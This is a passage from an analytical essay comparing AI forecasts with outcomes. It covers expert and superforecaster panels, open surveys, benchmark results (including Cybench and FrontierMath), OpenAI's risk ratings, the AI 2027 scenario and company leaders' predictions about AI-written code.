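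Parity is a weaker result than the one in the question, however, because noisy data can hide a difference between two groups. Metaculus' contests between AI bots and professional forecasters gave results consistent with ForecastBench's. Wilson reports that the professionals led the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Neither of the last two leads was statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer contest. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered specialised AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on traditional questions.

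Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, argues that ForecastBench isn't a fair contest. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from quick access to data. Researchers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually come out ahead by chance. Superforecasters on the panel also raised these points, and some of them expected an early AI win partly because they thought the benchmark favoured AI. Their error is more significant because the date they named now looks late even though they had allowed for a test that was easy for AI.

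### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys include many more researchers but require less work from each. In 2016, project lead Katja Grace invited researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Alexander later graded the answers and judged them "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges: AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

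Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with 740 researchers, most of them new, and their forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came late. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast for poker was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

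Alexander suggests that respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year of the survey, rather than really forecasting a date. His tables support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were 2026, exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 22 of the 32 were either 2027 or 2032, exactly five or ten years ahead. If he is right, the 2016 researchers did well because AI happened to reach the easier milestones around the dates their round numbers implied.

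The favourable verdict on the 2016 survey also looks less justified now. When Alexander graded the survey, the hardest milestones were still decades from their forecast dates, so they could not yet count against it. The researchers expected AI to reach one of these, proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, in 2066, but it has now done so, about 40 years early.

The survey of December 2024 seems to contain a similar error. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054, another round number at 30 years after the survey, for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several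 years. If the solution holds, the median was about 28 years too late for an event only 21 months away.

LEAP's panel came closer in *Wave 2* (2025), in which 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The panel's implied median date was therefore in the 2030s. Superforecasters largely agreed. LEAP's question was easier to satisfy because substantial help was enough. The panel also answered after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, which the researchers of 2024 could not have known.

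Part of that 10% reflects the rules rather than doubts about AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published to award a prize, and many panellists with low forecasts thought this made the 2027 date almost impossible. LEAP doesn't require an award, but it does require a credible report from the institute that someone has found a solution. The question could therefore still resolve as "no" for 2027 even if an AI's solution is correct, which would make the forecast look too fast.

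Panellists also disagreed about how far to trust AI companies. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Murphy and colleagues found that people with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Metaculus forecasters seem to have made a similar mistake when they gave little weight to OpenAI's warning about biological risk. In both cases the company's statement was a better guide than the crowd's median, though two cases are too few to show that company leaders are reliable.

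### Criticism of LEAP's scenario question

Small differences in wording can shift survey answers by decades. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply gave a median of 2138.

LEAP has drawn criticism for a question about general progress. In December 2030 the panel will vote on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, and in 2025 panellists forecast how the votes would split. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, argued that the question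 left no option for a world with little progress. Calling so much progress "slow" could also lead panellists to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

Connacher Murphy, a LEAP co-author, replied to Bouchard that panellists were choosing the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy also pointed to other survey questions that cover a wider range of outcomes. His reply reasonably explains how votes will be counted, but it does not rule out the possibility that the wording affected the answers. Ruling that out would require giving some panellists different scenarios and comparing the answers.

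Bouchard's other criticism led the institute to correct its wording. On average, experts had forecast that 23% of the panel would vote for "rapid", and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expected share of the vote equals a probability only in special cases, for example if everyone on the panel in 2030 agrees about which scenario came true. The forecasts also don't show how confident each expert was, since someone certain that 23% will vote for "rapid" gives the same answer as someone barely confident of it. The institute now refers to a share of panellists.

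Neither criticism affects the forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons, which are measurable numbers. If the scenarios did make panellists expect more progress, their real expectations were even lower than they appear, and so leaned further towards being too slow.

### Experts compared with superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than experts did. In LEAP's first surveys the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. The gap has since narrowed, and on several questions it has reversed.

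| Forecast | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Summer 2025 | 20% | 8% |
| Share of the panel that will call progress "rapid" in 2030 | Summer 2025 | 23% | 14% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | August–September 2025 | 25% | 45% |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Published February 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
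| 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | April–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2047 |

The last row gives the median year among people who assumed that it would happen before 2100. Superforecasters may have moved because they revise their views more readily. In the first survey and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 (a successful product, such as a brand of windscreen wipers) to 10 (an event that changes the fate of the planet). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters had more room to rise because they started lower, at 7.50 against the experts' 7.86, and they were still slightly below the experts in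 the second survey.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most and that AI experts did better. That fits the 2022 tournament but fits LEAP less well. On FrontierMath and the time horizon for the end of 2026, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts, and both were too slow. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters were closer than the experts.

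Occupation made little difference either. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff in pairs on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. But people in the same occupation disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, while one expert in ten gave at least 44.5%. With 277 experts answering, some of those high forecasts may have been lucky. LEAP's monthly surveys are due to continue until 2028, which will show whether the same people keep coming closest.

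## Open surveys that forecast one year ahead

An open survey accepts anyone who wants to answer. Its organisers have less control over who takes part than they would with a panel, but they can collect hundreds of forecasts on the same questions within a few weeks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI through articles and demonstrations, ran an open survey about 2025 with the AI Futures Project. This survey bears more directly on dangerous capabilities than LEAP's settled questions do, because respondents forecast results on a hacking benchmark and OpenAI's own risk ratings about a year ahead.

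*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The organisers advertised it on Twitter, to their mailing list and through their own networks. After filtering the data, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

The respondents were mostly junior and expected very fast progress, so they were more likely than other groups to forecast too fast. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. LEAP's median expert put a similar milestone, limited to non-physical work, in 2050. Three-quarters of the respondents also gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

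### Five benchmarks

The pace ratios below use the best scores from when the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
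| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Of the five benchmarks, RE-Bench is the closest to automated AI research. METR, which built it, scores the code that participants start from as 0 and an expert's reference solution as 1. Human experts with eight hours per problem had a median score of 0.66, and the best tenth reached at least 1.22. Respondents therefore expected AI to improve in one year from roughly a typical expert's score to near the top of the human range, and it did. The match is only approximate, because the outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would make the forecast too slow.

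The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were too low and later ones were somewhat too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and the rest after it. Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's reported score of 24% was already higher than the first group's median forecast for a year later. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been clearly too slow.

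That surprise was mainly about mathematics. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, had answered a week before the announcement. She graded herself on Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the outcome was 66.3%. It later revised the outcome to 72.6%, which raises the error from 6.3 points to 12.6 and makes the forecast moderately too slow. Even the revised figure is hard to interpret, because OSWorld's maintainers keep changing the benchmark. They altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so the starting score and the outcome come from rather different tests. Respondents with low forecasts had thought that OSWorld required AI to interpret images of the screen, which is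 difficult for language models, but much of the benchmark turned out to be possible without a graphical interface.

The median forecast was too fast only on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding problems, that companies tune their models for this benchmark, and that scores climb quickly once they reach the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with all three arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the actual score fell short of the forecast. Faulty problems probably don't explain the gap, since they make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and at least one model has solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's tests.

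The size of the SWE-bench error depends on whether o3's score is used as the starting point. That score, 71.7%, gives the lower pace ratio of 0.56, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded it because it came from the best of five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score at the end of December 2024 was 62%, which gives a ratio of (80.9 − 62) / (88 − 62), or 0.73.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too slow

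The largest forecast error was on Cybench, the only one of the five benchmarks that directly tests a skill useful in an attack. Its 40 exercises come from four competitions in which teams find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. The fastest professional team took 2 minutes on the easiest exercise and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

The median forecast was 62%, or about 25 of the 40 exercises. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 that Anthropic had set up, for an official score of 82%. Counting the missing exercise as a failure would lower the score to 80%, so the forecast was clearly too slow either way.

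A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI suggests two main reasons for the error. Many respondents stressed how hard the exercises were instead of extending the trend in scores, and it is not clear how they turned that difficulty into a number. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest skill at cyberattacks and attract scrutiny. The organisers' starting score was also out of date, since a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. That does not explain the whole error, because respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which would have raised 45% only to 72%.

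Better evidence was available within months. On OpenAI's professional hacking exercises, o1 had scored 23%, o3 scored 58% and Deep Research, an OpenAI research agent, scored 70%. By May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected o3 and Deep Research to score considerably higher than o1 on Cybench. Someone who revised their forecast then would still have been forecasting almost eight months ahead.

### What volunteers can show

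Most of these 421 people heard of the survey through organisations concerned with rapid AI progress, so they do not represent AI researchers or the public. Some also took little care over their answers. Several RE-Bench forecasts, for example, were above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the benchmark's seven problems.

The respondents' expectations make some of their errors more informative. If people who expect very fast progress still underestimate it, more sceptical people might have underestimated it further. This seems a fair assumption within the survey, since respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. It is less safe across groups, because the Metaculus forecasters who answered the same Cybench question came closer to the outcome than the survey respondents did, although they may have answered later and known more.

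On FrontierMath, the volunteers' forecast of 40% was also more accurate than the 31% from LEAP's experts, who had about half the lead time. But the volunteers who answered after the o3 announcement started from a higher score. OpenAI had reported 24% for o3 from its own tests, while o3 scored about 18.7% at best in Epoch AI's tests, close to the 19% from which LEAP's panel started. Some of the volunteers' accuracy may therefore come from the higher starting score rather than from better judgment about the pace of progress.

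Expecting faster progress in general did not help much. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names and results finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, and each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than happened.

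### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025. At that time OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories, before accounting for any safeguards.

| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
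| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled |

The "yes" in the third row is only weak evidence that the 30% forecast was too slow. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the right probability was 30% or 60%. A "yes" is twice as likely if 60% was right, so the odds move from even to two to one in favour of 60%. A "no" would have moved them almost as far the other way, to 1.75 to one in favour of 30%. We would need many such questions to tell with any confidence which probability was right.

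The three settled ratings are slightly more informative together. If the median probabilities were right and the questions were independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3). The chance would be higher if better models raise the ratings together.

The rules also made a "yes" easier to record than a "no". Deep Research reached medium for cybersecurity, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, reached medium for autonomy, before OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. The new system has no autonomy category, so if o3-mini had fallen short, the organisers would probably have annulled the question. The survey would then have lost a possible example of a forecast that was too fast.

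In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues also expected to annul the biology question, because OpenAI's new system tracked biological and chemical risks differently. They eventually settled it as "yes". That was reasonable, since OpenAI had by then given a High rating under the new system, but it required judging whether the two definitions matched. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of these decisions, kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

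Respondents' explanations show where their reasoning about biology went wrong. Under the old definition, a model could reach high either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a threat. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that AI would give beginners meaningful help, which was enough by itself to meet the definition. Forecasters who focus on the harder of two sufficient conditions will give too low a probability, even if they judge that condition correctly.

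Respondents also lacked a useful warning, because the survey closed before OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated this kind of help, though they may also have underestimated OpenAI's caution.

### Persuasion has no scored forecast here

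OpenAI dropped persuasion from its ratings, which left no rating to check the survey's forecast or the Metaculus forecast against. It said at the time that it would deal with the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

None of the settled questions in LEAP's early results or the AI Progress Tournament were about AI persuasion. These platforms, panels and surveys therefore provide no scored short-term forecast of it, although someone may have made one elsewhere. We cannot assume that such forecasts would err in the same direction as those about cybersecurity or biology, since forecasters erred in different directions even on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, two closely related benchmarks. A question about the result of a repeated experiment, such as how far a conversation with AI changes people's opinions, would be safer than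 one about a company's rating, which the company could remove.

### Revenue, public concern and the width of the ranges

Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. Many expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, however. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who expect AI to advance quickly may also overestimate how soon other people will worry about it.

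The respondents' 80% ranges were about the right width for the five benchmarks, with 557 of 684 ranges (81%) containing the outcome. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%. By contrast, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini surveyed his own readers and found that their ranges were too narrow, whether they erred high or low. AI Digest's better result may partly reflect who supplied ranges, since fewer than 40% of the benchmark forecasts included one. It also rests on only five outcomes, so a single unexpected advance could have changed it considerably.

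### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It asked about benchmarks, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work (uplift). The questions settle at the end of December. Cotra published her own median forecasts in January, and Manifold users opened betting markets that copied several of the survey's questions. Both give an idea of what informed people expected. The market odds below date from March, so traders knew about models that the survey's respondents had not seen.

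One question was about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. The organisers fit a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against release date, using the models that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. One lucky measurement affects a fitted line less than it would affect a comparison of the first and last models. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the median answer was between 3.5 and 4 months. One trader calculated that the doubling time was 3.7 months when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

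Cotra had expected slower growth. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes. That is 2.3 doublings in a year, or one every 5.2 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explained that the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours and that she had added a few hours in case growth had sped up. By early March she considered the forecast clearly too low, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The final doubling time may still be uncertain, because METR does not consider its measurements above 16 hours reliable.

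Another question was about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 37 benchmarks into one number. The record was 154 when Cotra made her forecast, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median of 169 continued the trend. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a little more, with a median between 170 and 175. Cotra calculated that 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, though she expected the actual score to be nearer 80% because progress slows close to the maximum. Todd reports 94% for September, which is already above both figures, so continuing the trend was too slow, at least on that benchmark.

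Revenue is also ahead of Cotra's forecast. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. By Todd's figure, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached $100 billion in July. On public opinion, traders in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* expected the share of Americans who think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits to exceed the share who think the opposite by 10 to 20 percentage points.

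Uplift will be the hardest of these measures to settle because people disagree about its present value. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, lists several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding and related work. METR found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.7 for AI research and development, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated 2 for coding. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. A forecast of 1.5 would be too fast by METR's figure and far too slow by Anthropic's.

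## Published scenarios and predictions by named people

Several people who publish forecasts under their own names have explained in detail what they got wrong. Some erred in both directions, expecting too much of AI coding in 2025 and then, after revising their forecasts, too little in early 2026.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people, during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its five authors, is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario includes numbers for many of its steps, so we can compare its early predictions with what has happened.

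AI 2027 follows the path that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI but that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks an event could take much longer than expected but not much less time. Events happening later than in the scenario would therefore be weak evidence that the medians were too early. This defence is weaker for predictions a few months ahead, where the most likely value and the median should be close.

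In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure is an average of separate ratios, which compare either amounts of progress or the time it took. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, a ratio of 0.19. The $500 billion valuation that came four months late gets a ratio of around 0.4, because OpenAI took about six months to reach it and the scenario allowed between two and three.

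The ratios varied widely. In this table the SWE-bench figure comes from the calculation above and the others are the authors' estimates.

| Measure | Pace ratio for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research (uplift) | 0.17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.19 |
| Valuation of the leading company | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph first published | 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon, against the corrected trajectory | 1.04 |
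| Revenue of the leading company | Slightly above 1 |

The time horizon has two ratios because the authors' first graph contained an error. The corrected trajectory comes from their actual model and is a central one among those that reach superhuman coding in March 2027, so its ratio of 1.04 is the better test of the model. But readers of the first graph saw the other curve, and anyone who planned around it overestimated progress.

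The blog Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and took the 17% uplift figure as a sign that the scenario was badly off course. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he and his co-authors had since lowered their estimate of how useful AI already was when the scenario began. He said uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI made research 1.3 times as fast, and expected 1.6 by the end of the year. They later decide that the starting figure was really 1.1 and the final one 1.35. Progress is then 0.05 out of the expected 0.3 (17%) if measured from the old starting figure, but 0.25 out of 0.3 (83%) if measured from the new one. Kokotajlo's reply is sound for the rate of progress, but AI was still less useful to researchers at the end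 of 2025 than the scenario predicted, and that level matters for predicting when AI will automate research. The real starting and final figures are also educated guesses, because nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research across a whole company.

The scenario's predictions about hacking and biological weapons had no numbers attached, so they did not count toward the 65% figure, which is almost no evidence about these two dangers. In the scenario, OpenBrain's newest model is a good hacker by late 2025 and could offer "substantial help" to terrorists designing bioweapons. The AI Futures Project judged the biological prediction to be on track because OpenAI had raised its rating to High and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a stricter level of its own safety rules. It considered AI very good at helping human hackers but was unsure how well AI could hack alone. The timing looks about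 right, at least for biology, although the companies' ratings partly reflect caution.

By July 2026 the authors thought the pace was closer to 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put it between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The new grade is not directly comparable with the old one, because the authors dropped the predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. Dropping the slow SWE-bench result would raise the average, while dropping computing power, which had mostly been on pace, would probably lower it.

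Some of the rise is real. Valuations were roughly back on the scenario's path by spring 2026, and revenue had moved well ahead of it. Todd notes that the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check after six months, had already found that one benchmark result was only weeks late. On 3 October, AI passed the computer-use score predicted for August 2025.

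The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. Its authors think their biggest error was expecting AI to become more prominent among the public's concerns, when it had not risen at all on the survey they had chosen. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021. It correctly described chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, but it also predicted that AI propaganda would surge and that AI persuasion would change people's political views. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about persuasion. This is one of the few persuasion forecasts whose date has passed, and it was too fast, though it looked up to five years ahead and named no measurable quantity.

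### The authors' changing timelines

*AI 2027*'s authors lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them. When they published it, Eli Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. By the end of 2025, his median for a somewhat easier milestone, the "automated coder", was early 2032. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

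| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents' coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected. New models had kept to the fast trend since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year of work rather than three. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 = 6.3), so roughly a third of his revision came from the lower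 requirement rather than from a faster trend.

A simpler method, added in August, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the starting value, which is disputed. Starting from 1.2, the top of METR's estimate, the same calculation gives May 2029. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported, it gives September 2027.

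*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives wide ranges. Lifland's runs from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th, and Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which some of the forecasters had not assumed before. The group revised its forecasts again in November.

These forecasts can't be settled yet because no automated coder exists. The forecasters lengthened their timelines while AI lagged behind their scenario, and were then surprised by how quickly new models improved. Other forecasters had the same experience. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that two coding models performed well above its author's expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again after he had taken those two into account. Ajeya Cotra,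 who had predicted faster progress than occurred on most benchmarks in 2025, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would double 2.3 times during the year. According to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, it rose from about 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks, already 1.3 doublings.

These three errors are not independent, because the forecasters watched the same few models and comment on one another's drafts. Kokotajlo has also said he partly defers to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt on how fast uplift is growing.

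### Todd's explanations for being too slow

Benjamin Todd expected faster AI progress than most people, but some of his forecasts were still too slow. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he included rough figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. In October 2026 he judged about three of those figures to be on track and three or four too slow.

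He also made formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. For the end of 2026 he expected 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and AI had passed both figures by the end of 2025. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too fast. By his count, three of five forecasts were inside his ranges and two were much too slow. Several had not yet reached their deadlines, so this count probably overstates how often he was too slow.

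Todd offers two explanations. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a quantity used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, the old trend gives a sevenfold rise over 20 months and the new one a 32-fold rise. A forecast halfway between them, measured in doublings, is a 15-fold rise. That is less than half the actual rise if the new trend continues, and about twice the actual rise if the old one returns.

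Such a forecast is reasonable when both trends look equally likely. It will probably be wrong, but nobody can know in advance in which direction. The same unknown affected most of Todd's forecasts, so his misses together are little more evidence than a single miss would be.

Todd's other explanation is that he added percentage points when progress multiplies, a real mistake that a forecaster can avoid without knowing the future. He did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. If a score has climbed from 5% to 10% in six months, adding gives 15% in another six months and 20% in a year, while doubling gives 20% and then 40%. Scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, so this mistake mainly explains forecasts made while scores were low. Todd says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts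 were more accurate afterwards.

### Were company leaders "only a little" too fast?

In Todd's ranking of forecasters, AI company leaders were mostly the only ones who expected too much, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months. The best-documented test is a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported in March 2025 that Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it after 12 months.

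He did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's own. Seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI wrote about half the lines Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. It expected the company as a whole to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the prediction.

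Anthropic took longer than Amodei predicted to reach 90%. In May 2026, 14 months after his prediction, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). By September 2026, Claude was contributing more than 90% of the company's code, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in 金融界's Chinese news brief *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, or two to three times the longest period Amodei had allowed. His prediction looks somewhat better if scripts and experimental code are included, since Anthropic's leaders already put that share above 90% in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026).

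The 90% prediction was far too fast for the industry as a whole. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers in which AI wrote 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), published a year after the prediction, said AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines, but offered no measurement. The two figures could differ partly because people discard much AI-generated code before it reaches a finished product.

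The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI research is automated, even at Anthropic. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would work less than twice as fast with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September, when Claude wrote more than 90% of the code, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

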